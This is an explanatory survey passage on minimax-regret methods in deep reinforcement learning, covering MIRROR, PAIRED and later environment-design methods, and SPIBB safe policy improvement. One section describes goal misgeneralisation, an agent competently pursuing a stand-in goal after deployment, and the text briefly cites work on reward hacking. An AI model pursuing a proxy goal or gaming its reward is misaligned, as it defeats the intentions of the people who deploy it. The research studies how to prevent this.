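The largest problems in the experiments described so far had a few thousand state–action pairs, and deep reinforcement learning handles far larger ones. A neural network takes the current state as input and outputs an action. The learner runs this policy many times, adjusting the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to collect more reward. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues used regret to train such networks. They acknowledge that Regan and Boutilier's elicitation papers and the safe-improvement paper by Petrik and colleagues rest on similar theory, but say, without explaining why, that these papers use "analytical solution methods that do not scale" to this type of deep learning. Five obstacles could justify the claim, and later work has found ways around most of them.

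### Too many states to list

The exact programs have a variable for every state–action pair and need every transition probability. Regan and Boutilier's two-server model requires 900 of these variables, called occupancy frequencies, and a transition matrix with 81,000 entries. A program that learns an Atari game from the screen typically takes the last four frames as its state, each with 84 by 84 pixels and one byte per pixel. This gives 256 to the power 28,224 possible states, a number with about 68,000 digits. Almost none of them can occur in a real game, but those that can are still far too many to list.

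The learner also rarely knows the transition probabilities. It usually has a simulator, which returns one next state at a time, so it can't write down the flow equations. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason linear programming fails when states are continuous and the dynamics are unknown. The paper extends the linear program of *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), which had named policy gradients (small changes to a network's weights that raise its expected reward) as one possible way to handle larger problems.

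Safe policy improvement has the same difficulty with its data. The method of Petrik and colleagues needs an error bound for every state–action pair. If the learner never sees the same image twice, their formula gives bounds above 2, the largest possible error, so the data cannot rule out any transition model.

A network avoids the list by using the same weights for every state. The learner can estimate a policy's value by averaging the rewards from rollouts (recorded runs of the policy), without calculating the policy's occupancy frequencies.

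### Rewards from a neural network

The exact programs also require the feasible reward set 𝓡 to be a polytope. In deep learning, a second neural network often computes the reward, and the uncertainty is about that network's weights. Suppose the network multiplies two weights, u and v, to get the reward for some outcome, and the user says this reward is at least 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit the answer, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives a reward of 0. The feasible weights form two separate pieces rather than a polytope. Even if the planner's policy and the rival policy are fixed, finding the worst feasible weights is no longer a linear program, and the worst case need not be at a corner.

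The planner could recover a polytope by treating the reward of every state–action pair as a separate unknown, but then it would again have too many variables.

Javed and colleagues use a sample of reward functions instead. They draw N of them from a probability distribution, which they can fit to a person's preferences between demonstrations, and score the same rollouts under each one. The estimated value under reward function rᵢ is

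vᵢ ≈ (1/n) Σ Σ rᵢ(s, a),

where n is the number of rollouts and the sums run over the rollouts and the steps in each. The reward functions can have any form, because the learner only evaluates them. Scoring takes extra computation but no extra interaction with the environment, which is often the slower part of reinforcement learning. To find the worst reward function in the sample for a given policy, the learner just compares N numbers.

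Their method maximises a weighted average of the policy's expected value and its conditional value at risk, which is its average value over a chosen fraction of the worst cases, rather than minimising max regret. But their derivation allows other measures of performance. The method would minimise max regret over the sample if the measure were the policy's value minus the best achievable value under each rᵢ, the expected value had a weight of zero, and the fraction were small enough to include only the worst case. The learner would first have to find the best achievable value for each of the N reward functions. A reward function outside the sample could still give a larger regret, as with the sampled models of Ahmed and colleagues.

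### A search that is hard even in small problems

Finding the witness is NP-hard even when the planner can list every state, so this obstacle exists even without deep learning. It appeared on small grids in the frozen-lake tests by Lutz and colleagues. With five possible models and 25 states, their algorithm proved its answer optimal in 91 seconds. With 36 states, it ran out of time after five minutes with a 5.7% gap between its best policy and its lower bound. With 49 states, the gap was 15.9%. A grid of 64 states with four actions per state has about 3 × 10³⁸ deterministic policies.

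Listing the nondominated policies also becomes impractical as the number of reward dimensions grows. When Regan and Boutilier increased the dimensions from two to eight, the average number of nondominated policies rose from about two to over 6,000, and a reward network can have millions of weights.

An approximate search may still find good policies in many cases, as the linear relaxation did for the two-server model, but it can't guarantee that it has found the worst case.

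### No proof that the rival policy is optimal

To calculate a policy's regret under one reward function, the planner needs the best value that any policy can achieve under that function. When it can list the states, linear programming provides this value together with a proof. The proof consists of numbers V(s) that satisfy

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every state and action. Any such numbers, averaged over the starting distribution, are an upper limit on the value of every policy. If some policy achieves the limit, it must be optimal. Checking the proof takes one inequality per state–action pair, so nobody can check it for every possible screen image.

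In deep reinforcement learning, the best available rival is a trained network. Dennis and colleagues define regret by comparison with a second agent trained "to optimality", but training alone can't establish that the agent is optimal. If it isn't, the estimated regret is too low. Because regret is a difference between two values, a small relative error in the rival's value can be a large relative error in the regret. Suppose the best policy is worth 100 and the planner's policy 97, so the true regret is 3. A rival worth 98 is within 2% of the optimum but gives an estimated regret of 1, and a rival worth 96 gives −1.

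In practice, training can fail to find the optimal policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) reports that a policy trained for one version of an environment sometimes earned less in that version than a policy trained for another. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the optimal policy for the current reward estimate in its theory, but states in a footnote that training isn't guaranteed to find that policy.

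Training a policy is also slow, and constraint generation needs a new rival policy in every round. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (2018) reports that, in large games, a similar method with trained policies can complete only far fewer rounds than it needs to converge.

This obstacle does not apply to baseline regret, because the comparison policy already exists. The learner only has to run that policy and estimate its value, not show that it is the best. The 2020 claim is therefore less convincing for the objective of Petrik and colleagues than for minimax regret, although the other obstacles still apply to their exact method.

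### Mixing policies within one network

Occupancy frequencies form a convex set, so for any two policies there is another whose frequencies are exactly halfway between theirs. The exact programs rely on this to find the best compromise, but a single network may be unable to represent that compromise. In the two-action example, with a sure reward of 4 and an uncertain reward r between 0 and 10, the best mixture takes the uncertain action with probability 0.6 and has a max regret of 2.4. A network that always outputs one definite action can't mix the two, so its max regret is at least 4. Even if the network can randomise, averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally average their behaviour.

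Training the planner and the adversary against each other can also fail to converge. Suppose each side repeatedly trains a best reply to the other's latest choice. When the planner takes the sure action, the adversary sets r to 10. The planner then switches to the uncertain action, the adversary sets r to 0, and the planner returns to the sure action. This cycle doesn't depend on the network's limits, because there is always a single action that is a best reply to a known r.

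If the planner and the adversary each change only a little at a time, the result can be worse than a cycle. Suppose the adversary starts at r = 10. The planner gradually moves to always taking the uncertain action, which has zero regret at and near r = 10, so no small change by the adversary can raise the regret. Training stops with an apparent regret of 0, although the regret at r = 0 is 4.

A learner can restore convexity by storing several networks and choosing one at random at the start of each run. The mixture's occupancy frequencies are the average of the networks' frequencies, weighted by the probability of choosing each network. Constraint generation also prevents the cycle, because the planner has to do well against every witness found so far, not only the latest one. Storing the networks takes memory but doesn't weaken any guarantee.

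### When the reward is linear in a few known features

The obstacles are much smaller if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), where φ lists the features and w contains the user's unknown weights. Let ψ(π) be the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π. The value of π is then w·ψ(π), and its regret against another policy g is w·(ψ(g) − ψ(π)). Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) call these totals successor features in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*.

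This is the 2009 formulation with fewer numbers. If each state–action pair had its own feature, ψ would be the vector of occupancy frequencies. With 12 features, a policy reduces to 12 numbers, whether the state is a grid square or a screen image, and the learner can estimate them from rollouts. Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error regardless of the number of states. If a feature's total always lies between 0 and 10, its average over 10,000 rollouts has at least a 95% probability of being within 0.14 of the true expectation.

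The user's answers are linear inequalities in w, so 𝓡 is a polytope again, this time in 12 dimensions. Constraint generation could then work as follows:

1. Choose probabilities pⱼ for the stored policies πⱼ that minimise δ, subject to wᵢ·ψ(gᵢ) − Σ pⱼ wᵢ·ψ(πⱼ) ≤ δ for every rival gᵢ and weight vector wᵢ found so far. With 50 stored policies, this is a linear program with 51 variables.
2. Treat each stored policy in turn as the rival and find the w in 𝓡 under which it beats the mixture by most. This is a linear program with 12 variables. Keep the w with the largest result.
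3. Use deep reinforcement learning to train a new policy for that w, and another for a weighted average of the weight vectors found so far, since the best compromise may not be the best policy at any of the extremes. Estimate the feature totals of both and add them to the list.

The planner could also choose questions in much the same way as before, asking about weights that are uncertain and multiply large feature totals.

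The loop can still fail if training misses a good policy. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers and loses c for each one it damages, where c is somewhere between 0 and 2. Training finds a fast policy and a slow one but misses a careful one.

| Policy | Parcels delivered | Parcels damaged | Value if c = 0 | Value if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
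| Slow | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Fast or slow, with equal probability | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Careful (missed) | 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 8 |

With the two policies in its list, the planner chooses the equal mixture and computes a max regret of 2. The mixture's true max regret is 4, because the careful policy, which is not in the list, is worth 8 when c is 2. The careful policy alone would have had a max regret of 1. Every feature total in the list is correct, so more rollouts of the stored policies would not reveal the mistake.

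Alegre and colleagues provide much of what such a planner needs. Their algorithm repeatedly chooses a weight vector w and learns a policy for it, until the learned policies include an optimal one for every possible w. These are the nondominated policies for linear rewards, called a convex coverage set in multi-objective reinforcement learning. Any suitable learning method can be used to learn each policy.

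They also combine the stored policies into a new one. In each state s, the combined policy takes the action a with the highest w·ψⱼ(s, a) over all stored policies j, where ψⱼ(s, a) holds the feature totals for taking action a in state s and then following policy j. If these totals are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy for that w. A regret calculation could use it as a stronger rival without another training run.

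However, Alegre and colleagues solve a different problem, in which the learner is told w before it acts and the goal is a small average loss over all w. Their proof that the list covers every w depends on finding an optimal policy for each chosen weight vector, which deep learning can't guarantee. The calculated regret also leaves out anything the features don't record. For example, if no feature records scratched floors, no weight vector in 𝓡 can express that the user minds them.

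### Constraint generation with trained policies

The year after Dennis and colleagues made their claim, Xu and colleagues published an implementation of constraint generation with deep reinforcement learning. They describe their method, MIRROR, as the first to calculate minimax regret policies with reinforcement learning. It plans patrols for rangers who divide their time among 25 to 100 areas of one square kilometre each. The rangers don't know how attractive each area is to poachers. An area's attractiveness affects how its wildlife population changes, so the uncertainty is in the transitions and not in the user's rewards.

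MIRROR stores a list of patrol policies and a list of possible attractiveness values, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the best mixture of stored policies for the planner and the best mixture of stored values for the adversary.
2. Train a new patrol policy against the adversary's mixture.
3. Train a rival policy and adjust the attractiveness values at the same time, so as to maximise the regret of the planner's mixture.

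Regan and Boutilier had used the same general method, double oracle, to compute maximin policies. MIRROR replaces the exact solvers with trained networks. Fully retraining the rival after every change in the attractiveness values would take too long, so the third step alternates between updating the rival, updating the values and updating both.

To allow for imperfect training, MIRROR also trains policies on slightly altered attractiveness values and adds them to the list. Xu and colleagues point out that the learner can evaluate a policy much more accurately than it can find the best one. Adding a bad policy does little harm because the planner can assign it zero probability, and a good one may be a better rival than the network trained for that role.

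They prove that the method gets within a chosen tolerance of minimax regret in a finite number of rounds. The proof assumes that each trained policy is a true best reply, but the same paper reports that training sometimes falls short. They also stop after ten rounds to save running time, so the theorem doesn't cover the program they ran. With exact replies, each round would give a lower and an upper bound on the minimax regret. With imperfect training, a poor rival makes the upper bound too low, and a poor patrol policy can make the lower bound too high.

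Xu and colleagues tested MIRROR on a simulator based on seven years of patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Across 30 trials in each setting, it had a lower max regret than all four alternatives, including a policy planned for the midpoint of each uncertain interval and one trained by the maximin rule. Its advantage grew as the patrols covered more time steps. But they calculated max regret only from the policies and attractiveness values on the lists, so the true figures may be higher. The comparison also probably favours MIRROR, because its mixture was chosen to do well on many of the same values.

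The problem was also much smaller than learning from images. The patrol network had two hidden layers, with 16 and 32 units, and the standard test lasted five time steps. Even with 100 uncertain parameters, running times stayed reasonable for rangers who plan once a month and could allow 5 to 15 hours of computing.

*Restless and Uncertain* (2021) adapts MIRROR to restless bandits, in which a planner can act on only a few of many processes at each step while the others keep changing. It proves that, with two possible actions per process, the method reaches the minimax regret policy in a finite number of steps if each side has finitely many strategies and every trained reply is a true best reply. The method still found good policies in experiments where these conditions didn't hold. The paper also shows that a policy that is best for one guess at the unknown parameters can have an arbitrarily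 large max regret compared with the minimax regret policy, so a robust method may be worth the effort.

### Which obstacles remain

Dennis and colleagues are right about the programs published by Regan and Boutilier and by Petrik and colleagues. But the claim is too strong if it means that the approach behind those programs can't work with deep learning, since MIRROR uses the same kind of constraint generation. A learner can remove some of the obstacles more fully than others.

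| Obstacle | Type | Way round it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable for every state–action pair | Representation | Estimate values or feature totals from rollouts | Sampling error, which more rollouts reduce |
| A reward computed by a network | Representation | Use known features or a sample of reward functions | No protection outside the features or the sample |
| A mixture that one network can't represent | Representation | Store several networks and choose one at random | Memory |
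| An NP-hard search for the witness | Complexity | Search approximately | The worst case may go unnoticed |
| A rival with no proof of optimality | Lost certificate | Train longer or compare several rivals | No valid upper bound on regret |

Only the last two affect the guarantee that made minimax regret attractive in 2009, which was that no policy could be better than the recommended one by more than a stated amount. When rival policies are found by training, the guarantee covers only the policies that have been found.

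These four implementations also don't use regret to decide what to ask a user. MIRROR and *Restless and Uncertain* deal with unknown dynamics, while Alegre and colleagues and Javed and colleagues deal with different or uncertain rewards but don't minimise maximum regret.

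## Estimating regret with trained agents (2020 to 2025)

Dennis and colleagues used regret to choose the situations in which an agent trains, and they called automating this choice unsupervised environment design. An agent trained in a simulator learns only from the situations it meets there, and a designer can rarely list every case that matters. The designer instead supplies a simulator with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses their values. Later papers call each set of values a level.

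The decision rules that Milnor compared correspond to ways of choosing levels. Domain randomisation draws them uniformly at random, which matches Laplace's rule. An adversary that minimises the agent's return (its total discounted reward) matches maximin. Such an adversary tends to build mazes with no route to the goal, and the agent learns nothing from them. An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing from an impossible maze, because even the best policy fails there, so the regret is zero.

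### The PAIRED algorithm

Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED) trains three neural networks. The protagonist is the agent that the designer intends to use, the antagonist stands in for the optimal policy, and the adversary designs the levels. The estimated regret in a level θ is

regret(θ) = U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ),

where U is the expected return. Training repeats four steps:

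1. The adversary produces a level.
2. Both agents play it several times.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's highest return.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it.

Dennis and colleagues found that using the antagonist's highest return made the estimate less noisy. However, it can also inflate the estimate when returns depend on luck. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a level's return is 1 or 0, whatever the agent does. The true regret is 0, but the antagonist's highest return over four attempts averages 0.94, while the protagonist's average return is 0.5. The estimated regret would therefore average 0.44 even if the two agents were identical.

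The levels become harder as training goes on. Reaching the goal sooner gives a larger reward, so the antagonist gets more reward in easy mazes. The adversary therefore does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. Once the protagonist can solve that maze, the adversary has to find a harder one.

### What the equilibrium result assumes

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy is a minimax regret policy if two conditions hold. The three networks must be in a Nash equilibrium, in which none can improve its own score by changing alone. The adversary and the antagonist must also be a joint best response to the protagonist, so that they can't increase the regret by changing together. The proof treats the adversary and the antagonist as a single player, like the 2009 adversary that chose both a reward function and a rival policy.

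The two-action example, with a sure reward of 4 and an uncertain reward r between 0 and 10, shows why the second condition matters. If the adversary sets r to 10 and both agents take the uncertain action without seeing r, the estimated regret is 0. No network can improve its score alone, since changing r changes both returns equally. But if the adversary switched to r = 0 and the antagonist also switched to the sure action, the regret would be 4. This is the protagonist's true max regret, compared with 2.4 for the best mixture of actions.

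Another theorem drops the second condition and shows only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. This holds in the example, but the guarantee is weak when the antagonist performs poorly. Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. They also tried two versions in which no fixed agent served as the antagonist, so the adversary and antagonist couldn't coordinate. Both did worse than the original in the maze tests.

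Dennis and colleagues also argue for minimax regret itself. They assume that every outcome is a success or a failure, and that the gap between the two classes is larger than any difference within either. Under these assumptions, they prove that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret selects a policy that does so too. In their example, one policy earns 75 in each of five levels. Five others each earn 100 in four levels and 0 in the remaining one, which differs for each policy. The risky policies have a higher average, 80, but their maximum regret is 100, compared with 25 for the reliable policy.

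The argument holds only if the planner chooses deterministically. A planner that picks one of the five risky policies at random earns 80 on average in every level, so its maximum regret is only 20, yet it fails a fifth of the time.

### The maze tests

The adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls on a grid of 13 by 13 tiles. The agents saw only a five-by-five area. Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonist, without further training, in human-designed mazes. The table gives the success rates in two of the hardest mazes, with 50 trials for each figure.

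| Test | PAIRED | Adversary that minimises return | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Regret was clearly the best training signal of the three, although PAIRED still failed most of these trials. All three methods did well in easier tests that changed only the number of walls, except that the return-minimising adversary did worse with 50 walls.

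The elicitation work deals with uncertain rewards, but in PAIRED's formal model the reward function is fixed and the free parameters affect only the transitions. The maze adversary does move the goal, which fits the model if the goal's position is part of the state. A designer might similarly represent a user's unknown preferences as a hidden part of the state, but Dennis and colleagues did not try this. PAIRED also never questions a user, and when regret is high it gives the protagonist more practice.

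### Whether the scores measure regret

Several later methods do without the antagonist. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates random levels, gives each a score and stores the highest-scoring ones for training. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels. Both usually rely on one of two scores, which use the agent's own value network (a network that predicts future return):

- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level minus the value network's prediction, averaged over the steps.
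- Positive value loss (PVL) averages the amounts by which results exceeded the predictions, counting any shortfall as zero.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested these scores in a simulator where a wheeled robot navigates by laser range readings. They collected 2,500 levels, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and compared each level's scores with its success rate. They conclude that the scores correlate with success rate and not with regret. In a solvable level, regret is roughly 1 minus the success rate, so a score that rises with success ranks these levels in the wrong order.

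MaxMC correlated only slightly with success, so it may be fairer to call it unrelated to regret than a measure of success. PVL was weakly related to how much the agent could still learn, but it varied so much that many levels the agent had already mastered also scored highly. The effect on training was still large. Agents solved the levels stored by PLR and ACCEL between 84% and 97% of the time on average, so much of their practice taught them little. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network predicts poorly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. They did not test the accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate, which compares two agents.

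Their replacement score, which they call learnability, is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in a level. The first factor is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the agent something to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. The table compares learnability with true regret and with a simplified form of MaxMC that uses the agent's average return in place of the network's prediction. Success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0.

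| Level | Success rate | True regret | Best return seen minus average return | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but the agent has never solved it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, and the agent solves it half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Decided by a coin toss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores are 0 for a solvable level that the agent has never solved, even though regret is highest there. A program that uses only the agent's attempts can't distinguish such a level from an impossible one. PAIRED could tell them apart, but only if the antagonist had learned to solve the level.

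In Sampling for Learnability, the agent attempts thousands of random levels, and the program stores those with the highest learnability scores. The agent practises on these, sometimes mixed with new random levels, and the program regularly replaces the stored set. On the single-robot task, the method took about 46 minutes of computing, compared with 42 for PLR and ACCEL.

Rutherford and colleagues measured robustness by drawing 10,000 random solvable levels and averaging each agent's success rate over the levels where it did worst. Their method beat the existing ones in single-robot navigation, in two families of grid worlds, and in separate tests with several robots. In single-robot navigation, the only method to match it trained on solvable levels chosen by 1 − p, which is close to true regret. This suggests that regret is a good training signal when it can be calculated, and that the poor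 results came from the estimates of regret.

The new score loses the connection to minimax regret. An agent could train indefinitely on levels of high learnability and still have a regret of 1 on a solvable level that it never solves. The method also assumes that every attempt either succeeds or fails and that the outcome doesn't depend on chance, which excludes the coin-toss level in the table.

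### When the worst case can't improve

Accurate regret can cause a different problem, which *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls regret stagnation. It arises when the agent can't tell some levels apart and no single policy is best in all of them.

In their example, two T-shaped mazes look identical, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The reward is 1 for the correct turn and -1 for the wrong turn. An agent that guesses gets 0 on average, so its regret is 1 in both mazes, and no other policy has a lower maximum regret. The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, which look different from the T-mazes and give a reward of at most 0.9.

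| Policy | Regret in each T-maze | Largest regret in an ordinary maze | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess in T-mazes, fail every ordinary maze | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Guess in T-mazes, solve every ordinary maze | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Minimax regret treats these policies as equally good. Once the agent guesses evenly, the adversary gets the most regret from T-mazes, so it stops choosing ordinary mazes and the agent may never learn to solve them. The exact programs of 2009 have a similar weakness. They return any policy with the smallest max regret, even if another with the same max regret does better under many feasible reward functions.

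Beukman and colleagues refine the rule by solving a series of games:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and the levels that the adversary uses against it.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in those levels.
3. Let the adversary choose from the remaining levels only, and minimise max regret there without changing the fixed behaviour.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

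In the example, the first game fixes the guess in the T-mazes. The second game has only ordinary mazes left, so the agent learns to solve them. Beukman and colleagues prove that every policy in the series remains a minimax regret policy for the full set of levels. They also prove that no step increases the largest regret in the remaining levels or changes the regret in levels already used. But the fixed behaviour can make the agent perform worse in later levels. If an ordinary maze at first looked exactly like a T-maze, the agent would have to act as it does in the T-maze until the views differed.

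They tested an approximate version, called ReMiDi, against PLR with exact regret as its score, so errors in estimating regret could not explain the results. In one game, the agent must choose the correct lever out of 64. The reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other, but rewards are ten times larger when the adversary hides the answer. Guessing with the answer hidden gives a regret of about 19.7, while regret can't exceed 2 when the answer is visible. PLR therefore trained almost entirely with the answer hidden. In that case, agents trained by either method found the correct lever about once in 64 attempts, the rate expected by chance. With the answer visible, the agent trained by ReMiDi always chose correctly, while the one trained by PLR did little better than chance.

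The ReMiDi agent also did much better than the PLR agent on simulated walking robots when the adversary could replace walking with an unguessable task. Its return was 257 for a four-legged robot and 344 for a two-legged one, compared with −50 and 126 for PLR.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce stagnation, which they say was not a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that inaccurate regret scores make stagnation less severe, so better estimates could make their refinement more necessary. ReMiDi also requires information about which observations can occur in which levels. Computing this exactly was possible in the tests but may be impractical in a complex simulator.

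### Regret and misgeneralised goals

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns a stand-in goal that matches the intended one in nearly all its training levels, then competently pursues the stand-in goal in new situations where the two differ. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner during training, so a mouse that learns to go there does almost as well as one that looks for cheese.

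They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal loses more than C under the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. In the other levels, any policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal is also optimal for the true one. With returns scaled from 0 to 1, they prove two results:

- If α is at most ε, some policy within ε of the best average return in training pursues the stand-in goal everywhere and loses more than βC after deployment.
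- Every policy within ε of the smallest possible max regret is within ε of the best average return under any mix of levels.

A policy that pursues the stand-in goal loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so it loses at most α on average in training. With C = 0.8 and β = 1, if 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy within 0.01 of the best average could lose more than 0.8 after deployment. The second result assumes that the agent can see the whole level. One policy can then be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible max regret is 0, and a policy whose max regret is within ε of that minimum loses at most ε in any level. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound on its loss increases by the regret that no policy can avoid, as in the T-mazes.

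The first theorem shows only that ordinary training can go wrong. The second gives a guarantee, but only for training that comes close to the smallest max regret, which is much harder than coming close to the best average.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three grid worlds. In Cheese in the Corner, the stand-in goal is the corner. In Cheese on a Dish, it is a dish that usually holds the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the mouse must open chests with keys, and the stand-in goal is to collect keys. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, while the test levels have ten keys and three chests. A mouse that values keys for their own sake therefore wastes time collecting them in the test levels.

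They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with separate runs at 0% and 100%. Agents trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. For regret-based training they used PLR and ACCEL, each with two ways of estimating regret. One subtracted the agent's latest average return from the best return seen in the level. The other subtracted it from the exact optimum, which a program calculated from the map.

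In Cheese in the Corner, all four combinations produced the intended behaviour with a 1% share of distinguishing levels. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, even 1 in 100,000. The adversary helped because it raised the share of these levels in training whenever the agent ignored the true goal.

Regret-based training still failed in some cases. PLR can store a level only after drawing it at random, so it was less reliable when distinguishing levels were very rare. ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even when the original training levels included no distinguishing levels, but only if its edits could create them.

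In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. With only three chests in a level, the agent seldom earned a high return by chance, so the best return seen was far below the optimum and the level appeared to have little regret. The level in the earlier table that was solvable but never solved is an extreme case of this error. Exact regret removed the problem, but calculating it required a solver built for these grids.

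Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the designer's reward function is correct on distinguishing levels. If it mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, going there would incur no regret, and the adversary could not increase regret by moving the cheese. They suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain on such levels, which would bring back the problem Regan and Boutilier studied, where the reward function is imprecise.

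## Comparing with a baseline in deep learning (2019 to 2026)

A learner that measures regret against an existing baseline doesn't need to train a second policy to approximate the best one, as PAIRED does with its antagonist. Records of the baseline in use show how much reward it earns. If the rewards are uncertain, the planner can score the same records under every possible reward function without training a new comparison policy for each. Uncertain transitions are harder, because the planner has to compare the two policies under models that differ from the real process. Petrik and colleagues' 2016 objective makes this comparison exactly, but optimizing it is NP-hard, so later researchers looked for versions that a neural network could learn.

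### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues, who published the final version of their method in 2019, avoid the robust optimisation by limiting which policies the planner may consider. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), counts how often each state–action pair occurs in the data. If the count N(s, a) is below a threshold N∧, the new policy must copy the baseline:

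π(a | s) = π_B(a | s) whenever N(s, a) < N∧.

The planner gives the rest of the probability in that state to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the baseline takes actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their estimated values are 4, 6 and 9, and C is rare in the data. The new policy takes B with probability 0.8. It keeps C at 0.2 because the estimate of 9 may come from one lucky observation.

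Finding the best policy that follows the copying rule takes about as long as solving the estimated model in the ordinary way. This policy may not be the best safe policy, because the rule also forbids some changes that a robust calculation could show to be safe.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true value is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

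ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) √( (2/N∧) ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_B, M̂)].

Here V_max is the largest possible absolute value of a return, and M̂ is the estimated model. The bracketed term is the estimated gain, which can't be negative because the baseline itself satisfies the copying rule. The corresponding 2016 bound for the estimated model depends on the least-observed pair, which may never occur in the data. This bound depends instead on N∧, which the planner sets.

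The guarantee is still far too weak to explain the method's results. In the first test, a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, returns lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95. With a threshold of N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is about 128, but the returns of two policies can differ by at most 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million observations per state-action pair. The evidence that the method is safe at practical thresholds therefore comes from experiments.

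In the grid, the baseline had a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the test 100,000 times with new random data and reported the overall mean and the mean of the worst 1% of runs. Solving the estimated model beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, even with large datasets. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples. The robust MDP method learned a policy that stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. Petrik and colleagues' reward adjustment did very well on average when its penalty parameter was 0.003, but poorly at 0.002 or 0.004, and even at 0.003 it had some catastrophic runs on small datasets. SPIBB was safe in nearly every setting.

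A variant lets the planner take a rarely observed action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. It has no safety proof, but it was safer than the original in most tests. It lost this advantage when a random policy had collected the data, probably because a reasonable baseline tends to choose better actions than chance. On random MDPs with a bad baseline, simply solving the estimated model did best, since almost any change was an improvement. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

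### Counting when no state repeats

To use the rule with a neural network, Laroche and colleagues changed deep Q-learning (DQN), in which a network learns the value Q(s, a) of each action by fitting it to targets computed from recorded transitions. For a transition with reward r and next state s′, their target is

r + γ [ Σ_rare π_B(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) + (Σ_other π_B(a′ | s′)) · max_other Q(s′, a′) ],

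where "rare" covers the actions with counts below N∧ in s′ and "other" covers the rest. Ordinary DQN takes the maximum over all actions, so a single overestimated action can distort the target.

Counting is the difficult part because a continuous state almost never occurs twice, so Laroche and colleagues use pseudo-counts. Each recorded transition with the same action adds max(0, 1 − d) to the count, where d is the distance between its state and the state being counted. A transition at distance 0.2 adds 0.8, and one at distance 2 adds nothing.

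They tested this on a simulated helicopter with nine thrust settings. The helicopter earns more if it is near the far corner when it leaves the area, and gets −1 if it flies too fast. Trained on 10,000 to 30,000 transitions, ordinary DQN was significantly worse than the baseline on average. The new version beat the baseline's average when N∧ was at least 1, and did better than the baseline in the worst 10% of runs when N∧ was at least 8.

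Distance is a sensible measure of how similar two states are when they describe a helicopter's position and velocity, but two screen images can differ in thousands of pixels and mean the same thing. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) names the lack of a good way to measure this uncertainty as the main limitation of SPIBB. Researchers had developed other pseudo-counts to encourage exploration, but these were not reliable enough for safety, where missing one poorly known action can be harmful.

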